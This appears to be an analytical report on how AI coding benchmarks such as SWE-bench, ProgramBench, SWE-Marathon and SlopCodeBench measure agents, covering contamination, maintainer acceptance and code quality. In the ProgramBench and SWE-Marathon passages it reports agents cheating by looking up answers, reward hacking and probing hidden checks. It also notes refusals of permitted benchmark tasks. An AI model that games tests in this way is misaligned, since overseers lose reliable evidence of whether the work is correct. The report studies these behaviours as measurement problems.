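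These examples show that all three models had seen some of the answers, but not how often a model relies on those answers during a test. OpenAI published no figure for the share of tasks that each model could recall. GPT-5.2's behaviour on the benchmark is stronger evidence of such reliance. It solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had considered almost impossible. In one Django task, the hidden tests required a parameter named `edit_only` that the description did not clearly specify. GPT-5.2's written reasoning included the parameter and the Django version that introduced it.

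An experienced Django developer might have known the same thing, and a model's recall of Django is useful to people who work on Django. But that recall doesn't extend to a carmaker's private code. For a buyer with a private codebase, it inflates the score, whether or not anyone considers it cheating.

A model can also pass the flawed tests without having seen the fix. The tests reject only some correct solutions, and o3 may have passed some of the 138 audited tasks in some of its 64 runs. A newer model may also be better at following a project's conventions. The name `get_annotation` resembles `get_visibility`, which the same test file imports, so a model could guess the name.

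An agent might also look up the answer during the test. To prevent this, Epoch AI blocks network access and deletes everything in each project's history after the issue, which includes the human fix. If a harness omits either safeguard, the agent could find the fix.

The audit may also have counted too many tasks as flawed. Epoch AI earlier estimated that 5 to 10 percent of Verified tasks contain errors, although it now rates the benchmark as flawed. If 5 percent of the tasks were flawed, a model could fail all of them and still score 95 percent.

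Anthropic has tried to measure how much memorisation affects its own models' scores. According to *SWE-bench*, an online summary of the analysis, a Claude model estimated the probability that each patch came from memory, and Anthropic then removed the suspicious problems from every model's score. At its reference threshold, this removed 8 to 15 percent of the problems and reduced Claude Mythos Preview's lead over Claude Opus 4.6 by at most 3.5 points. Memorisation that the filter can detect therefore explains little of the improvement from one model to the next. Both models' scores could still be too high by a similar amount.

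Outsiders cannot easily check such an analysis. The blog post *Incomparable SWE-bench Pro scores* criticises Anthropic for publishing a Pro score of 64.3 percent for Claude Opus 4.7 without identifying the problems it had flagged or reporting a score that excluded them. The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark* points out that OpenAI has its own interests, since calling a benchmark contaminated can cast doubt on rivals' results. But OpenAI's evidence also implicated its own GPT-5.2, and the company later retracted its advice to use Pro, so self-interest does not seem to fully explain its criticism.

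Newly written tasks offer a better check. DeepSWE consists of 113 long programming tasks written from scratch to avoid contamination. On SWE-bench Pro, Anthropic lists Claude Opus 5 at 79.2 percent and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at 64.6 percent. On DeepSWE, Opus 5 scored 68.8 percent and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 72.7 percent. With only 113 tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol's 3.9-point lead could easily be noise, but Opus 5's lead of almost 15 points on Pro had disappeared. Contamination, the broken tasks in Pro, or a real difference in the skills the two benchmarks test could explain the change. A buyer who saw only the Pro scores would have been too confident in the ranking.

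### Whether maintainers would merge the patches

Even a perfect set of tests checks only what the program does, but a maintainer also has to read the code and change it later. In March 2026 METR, a research organisation that measures what AI agents can do, published a study of how often maintainers would accept patches that pass SWE-bench Verified's tests.

METR recruited two active maintainers from scikit-learn, one from Sphinx, which generates documentation, and one from pytest, a testing tool. The three projects account for 95 of Verified's 500 tasks. The maintainers reviewed 296 pull requests by AI agents, 265 of which had passed the tests. The patches came from five models, ranging from Claude 3.5 Sonnet (mid-2024) to Claude Sonnet 4.5 (September 2025).

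The maintainers reviewed each patch on GitHub, much as they would review any other. METR did not tell them whether a person or a model had written the code. They could accept a patch or request changes, and had to give their main reason for a rejection. METR asked them to overlook missing tests, because nobody had told the agents to write any. This favoured the agents, since a real pull request normally needs tests.

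The maintainers also reviewed 47 of the original human patches and accepted only 68 percent, although the projects had already accepted all of them. Reviewers evidently differ about what is good enough, so METR divided each model's acceptance rate by this 68 percent baseline. If maintainers accepted 34 percent of a model's patches, its adjusted rate was 34/68, or 50 percent.

After this adjustment, the models' merge rates were on average 24.2 percentage points below their scores on the automated tests. According to METR, maintainers would not merge roughly half of the patches that pass. Without the adjustment, the gap was 34.9 points.

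METR's error estimates leave out the uncertainty in the baseline. With only 47 human patches, the 95 percent interval for the acceptance rate is about 55 to 81 percent, using a standard approximation. Recalculating with those two values gives a gap of 16 to 30 points. There is clearly a gap, but its size is less certain than it looks.

METR also checked whether the automated tests were wrongly rejecting good patches, as OpenAI's audit suggests. The maintainers reviewed 31 failed patches for 27 issues and found a valid patch for only one issue. This doesn't contradict OpenAI's audit, because its engineers had selected the tasks that o3 did poorly on.

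Some reasons for rejection matter much more than others. Some patches were verbose or broke the project's style rules, which a maintainer can fix. Others passed the tests but did not fix the reported problem, or broke other code. These last two faults would be the dangerous ones in safety-critical software, because the automated tests did not catch them.

The mix of reasons for rejection varied by model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed many more tests than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but maintainers also found more of its test-passing patches to be functionally wrong. With Claude Opus 4, many attempts that would have failed the tests with earlier models passed them and fell short only on code quality. Claude Sonnet 4.5 mainly improved code quality. GPT-5 wrote noticeably worse code than the Anthropic models, by the maintainers' standards.

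METR does not claim that the agents were incapable of writing acceptable code. Each agent had one attempt, whereas human contributors usually revise their code after feedback. Better instructions might have prevented many of the style problems. The maintainers judged patches for old issues without their usual automated checks, and may have recognised some of the human patches. The study covers only one harness and no model newer than Claude Sonnet 4.5.

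### Whether merge rates were improving

The gap does not seem to be closing. METR fitted straight lines to the five models' results and found that merge rates rose 9.6 percentage points a year more slowly than test scores. METR calls this evidence weak, and its own recalculations support that judgment.

| Data included | How much more slowly merge rates rose (points per year) | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
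| All five models | 9.6 | 5.5 |
| All five, without the human baseline | 15.5 | 4.6 |
| Without GPT-5 | 4.1 | 12.1 |
| scikit-learn only | −12.1 | 10.0 |
| Sphinx only | 21.4 | 7.6 |

The standard error measures the uncertainty in each estimate, and an estimate smaller than about twice its standard error could plausibly be due to chance. The sign is reversed for scikit-learn, which means merge rates there rose faster than test scores.

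The number of patches that passed the tests on these 95 tasks rose from 30 for the oldest model to 63 for the newest, or from 32 to 66 percent in about 15 months. The merge rate also rose, but by 10 percentage points a year less.

Much of the slope arguably comes from the oldest model. Merge rates hardly changed between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4, and poor code quality held GPT-5 back. The results for Claude Sonnet 4.5 are more encouraging, because its gains were mostly in quality. Five models are too few to decide between these readings, and only newer models could show whether the gap has closed.

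### An earlier test on larger changes

METR had made a smaller comparison in August 2025, with harder tasks. The human patches in that study changed more than 500 lines on average, compared with about 17 in the later one. METR gave 18 real issues to Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Fifteen came from stdlib-js, a JavaScript library with 8 million lines of code, and three from Hypothesis, a Python testing tool with about 100,000 lines. The projects' own developers had taken between 20 minutes and four hours on each issue, averaging 1.3 hours.

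The agent passed all the human-written tests 38 percent of the time, with a margin of error of 19 points. METR's staff then read 15 of its pull requests and found none that a maintainer could merge without changes. Four of the 15 had passed the human-written tests. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation, three had formatting or similar problems, and one did not implement the core function correctly.

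METR estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to finish a pull request that had passed the tests, about a third of the time a developer had taken to do the whole job. The agent had therefore done useful work, but someone still had to understand and repair it. That adds work for maintainers who already have to investigate a stream of AI-found defects, as Linux maintainers do.

This study is too small for precise conclusions, and its reviewers were not the projects' maintainers. It applied stricter standards than the 2026 study, counting missing tests and documentation as failures. METR also excluded several runs in which the agent had found the human solution on GitHub.

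Results on stdlib-js are not evidence about large systems in general, even though the library has 8 million lines. One task was to add a function that cuts a piece out of a text without splitting an emoji in two. The issue linked to a similar function, and the agent could do the work without understanding most of the library.

### Benchmarks that also grade the code

Newer benchmarks are meant to include the maintainer's judgement in the score. Senior SWE-Bench, from the data company Snorkel AI, reports two solve rates for each model. The "basic" rate counts the solutions that pass the tests. The "tasteful" rate counts only those that other language models also judge to meet standards of code quality and fit with the project's practices.

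The choice of measure can reverse the ranking. The following scores come from *Claude Fable 5 takes top spot on Senior SWE-Bench* (Ehrenberg, 2026).

| Model | Basic solve rate (%) | Tasteful solve rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 56.8 | 15.9 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 46.5 | 29.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 39.8 | 25.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 39.5 | 17.4 |

GPT-5.5 ranked first on the tests but last once quality also counted. Nearly three quarters of its passing solutions fell short on quality, compared with a little over a third of Fable 5's.

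Three weeks later, *Senior SWE-Bench gets a promotion* (Ehrenberg, 2026) presented a new leaderboard with more trials. Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol tied at 34.7 percent on the tasteful measure. Each solved 33 tasks, but only 13 of these were the same for all three, so a buyer could find large differences between them on a particular kind of work. Opus 5 scored 62.1 percent on the tests alone, so the gap that METR found in older models seems to persist in some of the newest.

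The quality scores are less stable than the test results. GPT-5.5's tasteful rate rose from 15.9 percent on the first leaderboard to 29.5 percent on the second. The number of tasks grew only from 88 to 95, which is too small a change to explain the rise. The second version also replaced the single judge with a panel of two models, but the panel tends to give slightly lower scores. The extra trials and different settings may explain the rest of the rise. Because the score nearly doubled for the same model, it is a poor basis for choosing between close competitors.

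The new leaderboard also reports pass^3, the share of tasks that a model solves in all three trials. Unlike pass@3, which requires only one success, it measures reliability. A model that succeeds on 80 percent of independent attempts has a 99 percent chance of succeeding at least once in three trials, but only a 51 percent chance of succeeding in all three.

FrontierCode, from the AI coding company Cognition, uses 150 tasks written by maintainers of the projects involved. It combines hidden tests with graded criteria for code quality. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 5 scored 53.4 on the benchmark's main set. The model did worse at higher effort settings because it tended to make changes nobody had requested. A brief instruction to stay within the task recovered most of the loss. This supports METR's view that better instructions can fix some of the problems that lead reviewers to reject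 code.

Both benchmarks grade a patch only when the agent submits it. They don't test the code after later changes, when poor structure would cause the most problems.

### Checks to make before using a score

- Find out which benchmark the developer used, and whether it left out any tasks.
- Check whether the agent had internet access or could see the project's later history, how many attempts counted, and whether a second model took over any tasks.
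- Compare models only in the same harness, and treat a gap of a few points as a tie.
- Look for results on tasks that are newer than the model's training data or that their authors wrote from scratch.
- Ask how many of the passing patches human reviewers would accept, and how long the others take to repair.
- Compare the tasks with the intended work, including the programming language, the size of the changes and how well the project's own tests would catch a regression.

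## Building a whole program

When an agent fixes a bug, someone else has already chosen the program's language, divided the code into files and decided how the parts communicate. An agent that builds a whole program has to make these choices itself, and a poor choice can affect everything it writes afterwards. ProgramBench tests this ability by asking agents to recreate 200 real programs, and its results show that a copy can pass nearly every test and still be incomplete.

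### How ProgramBench tests a copy

The agent can run the original program but not read it, has no internet access, and may write its copy in any language. The originals range from a 212-line tool to a project with 2.7 million lines.

Yang and colleagues had a separate agent write the hidden tests. It read each program's source code, ran the program on many inputs and recorded the results. For jq, a tool that extracts data from JSON files, a test might give the copy a small file and check that it returns the same text and exit code as the original. An exit code is the number a program returns to report success or failure. The agent also measured which lines of the original the tests had run, then wrote more tests to reach the rest. The researchers then discarded any test that the original failed or that a dummy program passed. The median program has 770 tests.

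ProgramBench avoids the most common flaw that OpenAI found in SWE-bench Verified, where tests required names that the agent could not have known. The agent can run any tested command on the original program and see the expected result. An audit of all 200 tasks found no test that used an undocumented option.

The tests can still miss errors. In a sample of 100 programs, they ran an average of 79.7 percent of the original's lines, compared with 56.8 percent for the projects' own tests. But for the video converter FFmpeg they ran only 46.7 percent, so a copy could pass every test and still fail to reproduce what the rest of the code does. The tests also ignore speed and memory use, so a copy could get full marks even if it ran a hundred times slower than the original.

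Telling agents not to cheat was no substitute for blocking the internet. When Yang and colleagues left the internet on and told agents not to cheat, a panel of nine AI judges flagged 36 percent of Claude Sonnet 4.6's runs for cheating, and about 20 percent of those by Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash. The judges disagreed with one another on 40 to 57 percent of these models' tasks, so the researchers could not have reliably removed the cheating runs afterwards.

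An agent without internet access may still remember the source code from its training. To test for this, the researchers reran the benchmark and required each copy to be in a different language from the original. Scores fell noticeably for Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, which may mean those models had been relying on memory, but rose for all three GPT models. Neither result is conclusive, because a model could translate code it remembers, or do better because the rule pushed it towards a language it handles well.

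### From no solved programs to almost one in five

As of May 2026, no model had fully reproduced a program. The best model, Claude Opus 4.7, passed at least 95 percent of the tests on six of the 200 programs (3 percent).

A copy that passes 95 percent of 770 tests still fails about 38 of them. The failures might all come from one missing option that few people use, or from 38 separate faults, so a buyer can't tell from the score alone how much repair the copy needs.

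Most of the agents stopped working while their program was still wrong. They had up to six hours and 1,000 steps for each program, and in 98.1 percent of runs they submitted voluntarily. GPT-5.4 typically used 17 commands per program.

The first complete solution came within a week. On 12 May, Lieret (2026) announced in *The first ProgramBench task was just solved by GPT 5.5 high/xhigh* that GPT-5.5 had solved one program at each of its two higher effort settings, once in C and once in Python.

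By November the best scores were much higher. A copy of Vals AI's leaderboard dated 9 November 2026 lists Claude Fable 5.2 at 19.0 percent, Claude Opus 5.5 at 18.5 percent and GPT-6 Astra at 5.5 percent. These figures are second-hand, but they are consistent with a result Vals AI published itself. *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) reports a score of 7.00 percent, ranked third of 66 models, which is where that score would rank if only Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 had higher ones.

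The scores appear to count whole programs rather than individual tests. All four are multiples of half a percent, which is one program out of 200, and the margin of 1.81 points that Vals AI gives for the 7.00 percent score is the standard error for 14 successes in 200 attempts. It is unclear from these figures whether a success means passing every test or only 95 percent of them, so the best score has risen from either 0 or 3 percent to 19 percent in six months. Either way, the best model failed on about four programs out of five.

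Such a jump can come from a small improvement in accuracy. Suppose a program has 770 tests and a copy has the same independent chance of passing each one. If that chance is 99 percent, only about one copy in 2,300 passes them all. If it is 99.8 percent, about one in five does. These figures are only illustrative, because one missing feature can cause many tests to fail at once, but they show how a resolve rate can stay near zero while models improve, then rise quickly.

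Some of Anthropic's scores may also include the work of a second model. Vals AI let other models take over when Fable 5.1 refused a task, as it had with Fable 5. Fable 5.1 often refused tasks in biology and computer security. SRE Bench was the most affected of Vals AI's benchmarks, with other models helping on 195 of 262 tasks. Fable 5.1 scored 22.90 percent there with their help and 10.69 percent when Vals AI counted those tasks as failures. Vals AI's list of adjusted scores doesn't include ProgramBench, but refusals could have affected that score too, because probing a compiled program to work out its behaviour resembles security research. A fair comparison between Fable models and others would need to account for how many programs the fallback models worked on.

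### Which programs stay hard

In the May results, programs that were difficult for one model were usually difficult for the others. The models did best on small command-line tools such as nnn (a file manager) and fzf (which searches lists). They did worst on large or intricate programs, including FFmpeg, Typst (a typesetting system), ast-grep (which searches code by its structure) and the PHP interpreter.

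Size explains part of this. FFmpeg has 486,000 lines of code and the PHP interpreter has 278,000. Typst has only 56,000, fewer than the database SQLite, but it is a typesetting system with many features that interact on the same page. The number of interacting features may matter as much as the number of lines.

*When Are Parallel Subagents Effective for Coding?* (Lyu, Yin and Zhang, 2026) found that ProgramBench's hard programs were still hard several months later. It tested three generations of OpenAI's GPT Sol models on 16 of the 18 programs that the benchmark rates as hard. It left out the PHP interpreter and Miller because each has over 14,000 tests and scoring them repeatedly was impractical. Working alone, the newest model, GPT-6.1 Sol, passed 73.5 percent of the tests on average. The paper reports the share of tests passed because the official solve rate was zero for nearly every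 run on these programs.

### How the code differs from human code

Even when a model's copy works fairly well, its structure is usually unlike the original's. Yang and colleagues compared 207 copies that passed at least 75 percent of the tests with their originals. The median copy had 1,173 lines in three files, while the median original had 3,068 lines in 15 files. Most of the models they examined in detail wrote between a tenth and a third as many functions (named pieces of code that each do a job) as people had, and made each one longer, which usually means that each does more.

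Some of the difference in length is harmless, because the agents often chose Python, which tends to need fewer lines than C or Rust. Some of it comes from missing functionality, since a copy can fail a quarter of the tests and still be counted. The comparison also covers mainly smaller programs, because the models rarely passed 75 percent of the tests on the large ones. These explanations account less well for the small number of files, which means that a programmer who wants to change one feature has to find it among everything else in the same file.

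Models also differ in how they write code. Claude Sonnet 4.6 built its programs gradually and modified existing files about 18 times per program. GPT-5.4 wrote nearly all of its code in one step, and in 39.5 percent of its runs it never changed a file after creating it. By contrast, most of the work on software that people use for decades is changing existing code.

Newer models write code that is closer to the human version. Lyu and colleagues let agents work for many hours on three hard programs: delta, which displays differences between files; lightningcss, which compresses web page style sheets; and solar, a compiler for the Solidity language. The table gives medians over the three programs. The second-to-last row is the average, over all functions, of one plus the number of branches in the function. A branch is a point where the program can take either of two paths, and a tester has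 to consider both.

| | GPT-5.6 Sol, one agent | GPT-6.1 Sol, one agent | GPT-6.1 Sol with subagents | Human original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | 4,193 | 8,341 | 16,130 | 27,030 |
| Files | 1 | 21 | 26 | 99 |
| Functions | 113 | 331 | 616 | 1,671 |
| Branches per function, plus one | 25.6 | 17.6 | 13.2 | 4.5 |
| Tests passed (%) | 75.2 | 92.2 | 94.0 | 100 |

Between the two generations, a single agent went from producing one file to producing 21. But when it passed 92 percent of the tests, its functions still had about four times as much branching as the original's. A buyer who looked only at the test results would miss most of this difference. Three programs are a small sample, and a different structure is not always worse, though long functions with many branches are hard to check.

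### Stopping too early

A subagent is a separate agent that the main agent starts to do part of the job. It has its own conversation, works on the same files and reports back. Lyu and colleagues studied whether using subagents produces better programs, and found that the answer depended largely on when an agent decides it has finished.

On 30 randomly chosen ProgramBench programs, using subagents raised the share of tests passed by 1.2 to 4.7 percentage points, depending on the model, but roughly tripled the cost. A single agent did as well or better at the same cost.

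The older model gained more on the hard programs. The researchers read 17 runs in which GPT-5.6 Sol worked alone. In every run, it stopped right after one of its own checks passed, but its checks were too narrow. For example, when it rebuilt skeema, a database tool, its tests never connected to a database.

The researchers then added an instruction to try all of the original program's commands and options before writing any code, and to check every recorded result before finishing. On atlas, a tool for managing database structure, GPT-5.6 Sol had passed 47 percent of the tests alone and 77 percent with subagents. With the instruction and no subagents, it passed 75 percent. The table gives the averages for all 16 hard programs.

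| Model | One agent (%) | Time before stopping (minutes) | Gain from subagents (points) | Gain from the instruction (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 56.4 | 32 | 8.8 | 6.7 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 55.5 | 19 | 6.0 | 0.8 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 73.5 | 67 | 2.8 | −1.5 |

GPT-6.1 Sol worked twice as long as GPT-5.6 Sol before it stopped, and the extra help no longer made much difference. It passed 88 percent on atlas without that help. Newer models therefore seem to do better partly because they check their work for longer, although GPT-6.1 Sol may also be better at programming in general.

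The smaller gains in the table may be noise. Two runs of GPT-5.6 Sol with the same setup differed by about 7 points per program on average. By a rough calculation, differences of that size could shift an average over 16 programs by about 2 points. Noise could therefore explain the 2.8-point gain, but not the 8.8-point gain.

Agents that worked longer did not always check their work better. In one experiment, researchers took a copy of delta on which GPT-6.1 Sol had already spent many hours, then had one agent continue its old conversation and others start on the same code with an empty one. The first agent spent an hour on syntax highlighting, the only open item in its notes, and after six hours it passed no more tests than before. The new agents looked at many features and passed 10 to 20 more tests within half an hour. The difference was much smaller on the other two programs. Still, a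 team that keeps an agent working for days could try a fresh start before paying for subagents.

### The value of an oracle

The instruction that helped GPT-5.6 Sol works only if there is an original program to run. The agent can then check whether its own program is right by comparing the two programs' outputs, and it can repeat this check as often as needed without human help.

Lyu and colleagues also used NL2Repo, a benchmark in which the agent builds a Python library from a written specification and has no original to run. The gain from subagents on this benchmark was no larger on hard tasks than on easy ones. The researchers suggest this is because the subagents' extra checks had no original to compare against. That explanation is plausible but unproven, since the two benchmarks also differ in other ways.

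An exact specification can partly replace an oracle. Zero2Repo, a benchmark from October 2026, gives the agent one document listing the required behaviour and another specifying the names and formats of the program's commands and functions. The agent starts from an empty folder, cannot run the original and has two hours. To complete a task, its program must pass every hidden test. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026) report in *Zero2Repo* that GPT-6 Astra still completed 15 of 17 tasks in OpenAI's Codex harness.

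Many of these tasks have unusually clear right answers because public standards define much of the behaviour in detail. Examples include reading configuration files in the TOML format, generating one-time passwords and splitting web addresses into their parts. The first 11 tasks also come from well-known projects that were very likely in the models' training data, and the researchers expect lower scores on unfamiliar projects.

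The only task that no model completed is a navigation filter, which combines sensor readings into an estimate of position and movement. The best attempt passed 316 of 320 tests, and GPT-6 Astra passed 308 in Codex. If such a program were steering a vehicle, an engineer would need to know what the four failed tests checked, because they might concern the wording of an error message or a position that is wrong by a kilometre. Yang, Shi and colleagues have not yet traced the failed tests to their causes.

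For most models, near misses like this were the usual failure. Of 121 submissions that failed, 95 passed at least 90 percent of their tests and 23 passed at least 99 percent. Another 51 runs never got a complete result, mostly because the agent ran out of time or quit without submitting. Better checking may help with the near misses, but models that never submit need better time management.

### Why whole-program scores differ so much

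GPT-6 Astra completed 88 percent of the tasks in Zero2Repo but apparently only 5.5 percent of those in ProgramBench. In both benchmarks, the agent must write a whole program that passes hidden tests, so a buyer who saw only one score could badly misjudge the other.

The benchmark *SWE-Marathon* (Desai, Hu and colleagues, June 2026) tested 13 combinations of model and harness on 20 very long tasks, with five attempts at each. Every combination succeeded in fewer than 30 percent of its attempts. The tasks include building a payment service and rewriting Kubernetes, which manages programs across many computers, in another language. The researchers estimate that each task would take an expert 40 to 400 hours. An average run used 27.2 million tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes.

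| Benchmark | What the agent receives | Tasks | Best result |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProgramBench | A program to run and its documentation | 200 | None solved in May 2026; 19.0% in the November copy of Vals AI's table |
| Zero2Repo | Detailed requirements and fixed interfaces | 17 | 15 solved, October 2026 |
| SWE-Marathon | Instructions, a starting environment and usually some visible tests | 20 | Under 30% of attempts, June 2026 |

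The age of the models accounts for part of the spread in scores. The newest models in SWE-Marathon were Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, and later models might do much better. But age cannot explain the gap between Zero2Repo and ProgramBench, because the same models appear in both.

The gap is probably mainly because ProgramBench makes the agent find out more for itself. Zero2Repo's documents list the behaviour that the tests check. In ProgramBench, the agent has to discover that behaviour by trying commands on the original program, and it fails if it never tries one that matters. ProgramBench also includes much larger programs, and its tasks have a median of 770 tests, which gives more chances to fail than the 320 to 507 tests in the Zero2Repo tasks that the leading models failed.

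Many of SWE-Marathon's tasks are also harder to pass because they have several kinds of check. A rewritten program may have to be both correct and fast enough. For some products, such as a copy of the chat service Slack, another AI agent operates the finished program through its user interface. The task's score is the lower of the automated checks' result and the agent's, so a product that passes the automated checks still fails if the agent can't use its menus.

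Longer tasks also give agents more opportunities to cheat. Desai and colleagues found signs of reward hacking in 13.8 percent of runs, or about 180 of 1,300. This figure comes from an AI judge and includes failed attempts, such as probing the hidden checks for a weakness. Before releasing the benchmark, the researchers had an agent look for ways to pass each task without doing the work and repaired the tasks where it succeeded, but agents still tried to cheat. On safety-critical work, an agent that disables a failing check could do more harm than one that leaves it failing.

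FrontierSWE is more open-ended. It gives agents 20 hours for each of 17 engineering and research problems and grades the results with hidden checks. Desai and colleagues note that its developers also recorded cheating attempts, and that instructions not to cheat were no longer effective on tasks this long. Scores are also harder to interpret when a problem has no fixed end point, because the grader has to decide what counts as good enough. A percentage on such a test is not comparable with a percentage of programs finished.

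The order of the models also changes between benchmarks. In the November copy of Vals AI's table, Claude Opus 5.5 solves more than three times as many ProgramBench tasks as GPT-6 Astra. On Zero2Repo, GPT-6 Astra solved 15 of 17 tasks in its best harness and Opus 5.5 solved 14. In their other harnesses, they solved 12 and 11, respectively. With one run per task, these differences could easily be due to chance. A score of 15 is compatible with a true success rate of about 66 to 97 percent. So there is little evidence so far that whole-program scores even rank the best models correctly.

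### A compiler and a port

In February 2026, Anthropic published Nicholas Carlini's account of a project to build a C compiler, a program that translates C source code into instructions a processor can run. According to Lyu and colleagues' summary, 16 Claude agents working in parallel wrote the compiler, which has 100,000 lines and can build a bootable Linux kernel. It is more than 11 times as long as the median program in ProgramBench.

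A C compiler is a good task for an agent because established compilers such as GCC provide an excellent way to check the result. Anyone can compile the same source code with both compilers and check that the resulting programs behave alike. SWE-Marathon includes a similar task, in which the agent writes a C compiler in Rust and has to match GCC on 896 tests.

The kernel is also a demanding test, because if it starts, the new compiler has translated a lot of intricate code correctly. But any one computer uses only part of the kernel, and much of that part doesn't run during start-up, so a wrong translation could go unnoticed. Such a fault is a particular problem in safety-critical work because it can make a program dangerous even when its source code is correct.

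The other project ported Bun, a program that runs JavaScript outside a web browser, to Rust. Porting means rewriting a program in a different language while keeping its behaviour. The port of Bun's 535,496 lines reportedly took 11 days, or almost 49,000 lines a day. At an assumed reading speed of 500 lines an hour, about a dozen people working full-time would need all 11 days to read the code once. Confidence in such a port has to come mostly from tests and comparison with the old version.

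In a port, the old program serves as the test oracle, meaning that the new program's behavior can be checked against it. Earlier developers have also settled most of the requirements by deciding how each feature should behave. An agent could therefore port programs very well and still be poor at designing a system that nobody has built before. A faithful port will also reproduce any dangerous fault in the old program, and comparing the two programs will not reveal it.

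Two successful projects also can't establish a success rate, because people publish projects that work and the number of similar attempts that failed is unknown. SWE-Marathon is less impressive but more informative, because it counts every attempt at a fixed list of tasks, including several ports to Rust. To use the compiler or the Bun port as a precedent, a company would need to know how often people corrected the agents and how many faults have been found since.

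## Maintaining the same code through many changes

Poor design mostly causes problems during later changes, so a test that ends after one change can't measure them. Suppose an agent writes a tool that searches Python files for a piece of text. It could spread assumptions about Python through every function or keep them all in one module, and either program would pass the tests. If users later want to search JavaScript and C++ files too, the first program would need a rewrite, while the second would need only two more modules.

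The computer scientist Meir Lehman's laws of software evolution, which grew out of his studies of large systems in the 1970s, describe how such costs build up. One law holds that a program in use must keep changing or become less and less useful. Another holds that it grows more complex as it changes unless someone works to prevent this. *SWE-CI* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) cites Lehman alongside an estimate that maintenance makes up 60 to 80 percent of software's lifetime cost.

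SWE-bench and ProgramBench don't test whether an agent can maintain its own code through many changes. SWE-bench starts every task from code that people wrote, and ProgramBench ends when the agent submits its program. A benchmark can measure how much an agent's design decisions complicate later changes only if the agent has to build on its own earlier code.

### How SlopCodeBench works

*SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on extending their own programs step by step. It has 36 problems, written by hand and each divided into three to eight checkpoints, for a total of 196 checkpoints. At the first checkpoint, the agent gets a specification and an empty folder. At each later one, it gets a new specification and the code it has written so far, but no record of its earlier conversation.

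The search tool above comes from one of these problems. At the first checkpoint, the tool must search Python files for exact text and simple patterns, and the second adds JavaScript and C++. The third adds searches by code structure, such as finding every call to a function whatever its arguments. The fourth adds automatic fixes, and the fifth adds Go, Rust and Java. An agent that planned for new languages at the start has much less to do when later checkpoints add them.

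The specifications describe only what the program must do when run, so the agent makes all decisions about files and functions. It sees a few examples but never the tests.

Under the strict measure, an agent solves a checkpoint only if its program passes every test, including those from earlier checkpoints. If the agent never repairs a mistake, it therefore fails every later checkpoint too. The isolated measure leaves out the tests from earlier checkpoints. The core measure counts only the tests of behaviour that the specification states or shows.

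### Measuring how code deteriorates

Orlanski and colleagues also measure the quality of the code after each checkpoint. Structural erosion is the share of a program's complexity that sits in its most complicated functions. It uses cyclomatic complexity (CC), which is one plus the number of branches in a function. Each function f gets a "mass" that also depends on its length in source lines (SLOC):

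mass(f) = CC(f) × √SLOC(f)

erosion = (total mass of functions with CC above 10) / (total mass of all functions)

The following toy program has three functions. In one step, the agent adds three branches and 13 lines to the last of them.

| Function | CC before | Lines before | Mass before | CC after | Lines after | Mass after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read options | 4 | 16 | 16 | 4 | 16 | 16 |
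| Load rules | 6 | 25 | 30 | 6 | 25 | 30 |
| Find matches | 9 | 36 | 54 | 12 | 49 | 84 |
| Total | | | 100 | | | 130 |

Before the change, no function has a CC above 10, so erosion is 0. After the change, erosion is 84/130, or 0.65. If the agent had put the three branches into a new function, erosion would have stayed at 0. One function crossing the threshold can change a small program's score this much, so averages over many programs are more informative than single scores.

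The other measure, verbosity, is the share of lines that are wasteful or repetitive:

verbosity = (lines that match a wasteful pattern or duplicate other code) / (all lines)

The researchers wrote 137 rules to detect the wasteful patterns. If a 200-line program has 40 lines that match a rule and 30 duplicated lines, and 10 lines are in both groups, its verbosity is 60/200, or 0.30, because each line counts only once.

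### Few complete solutions, and more tangled code

None of the 15 models that Orlanski and colleagues tested solved a whole problem. GPT-5.5 had the best strict rate, solving 29 of the 196 checkpoints (14.8 percent). Those 29 were spread over 18 problems, or about 1.6 per problem, while the average problem has 5.4 checkpoints. GPT-5.5's core rate was 66.8 percent, so it usually got the main features working but failed on the details or on older behaviour.

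Across all models, the share of checkpoints that passed the core tests fell from 64.6 percent at the start of a problem to 35.5 percent at the end. The average cost of a checkpoint more than doubled. The lower pass rate could come from the agents' own bad code or from harder requirements. SlopCodeBench can't separate the two because it has no matching runs that start from clean code.

Newer models have barely improved the strict rate. On the current leaderboard of Snorkel AI's *SlopCode Bench*, GPT-6 Astra has the highest strict rate, at 16.3 percent, but it passed only three more checkpoints than GPT-5.5.

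| Model and effort setting | Strict (%) | Isolated (%) | Core (%) | Cost per checkpoint | Erosion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, extra high | 16.3 | 31.6 | 69.4 | $3.87 | 0.56 |
| GPT-5.5, high | 14.8 | 28.1 | 66.8 | $1.51 | 0.49 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, extra high | 14.3 | 32.1 | 70.9 | $3.84 | 0.66 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, medium | 14.3 | 29.6 | 74.0 | $0.99 | 0.70 |
| Claude Fable 5.1, extra high | 13.3 | 27.6 | 72.5 | $7.91 | 0.47 |
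| Claude Opus 5.5, extra high | 12.8 | 27.6 | 71.9 | $4.17 | 0.50 |

Snorkel AI ranks the models by isolated rate, which puts GPT-5.6 Sol first. The strict rates in the table are so close that chance could explain their order. Claude Opus 5.5 did slightly worse with more effort, at four times the cost. Over roughly the same period, the best ProgramBench score rose from at most 3 percent to 19 percent, so progress at building a program has not brought similar progress at extending one.

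The leaderboard's verbosity figures warrant some caution. For GPT-6 Astra, the leaderboard lists 83 percent of lines as matching a wasteful pattern but verbosity as 16 percent, although verbosity should include all of those lines. The two columns evidently use different definitions.

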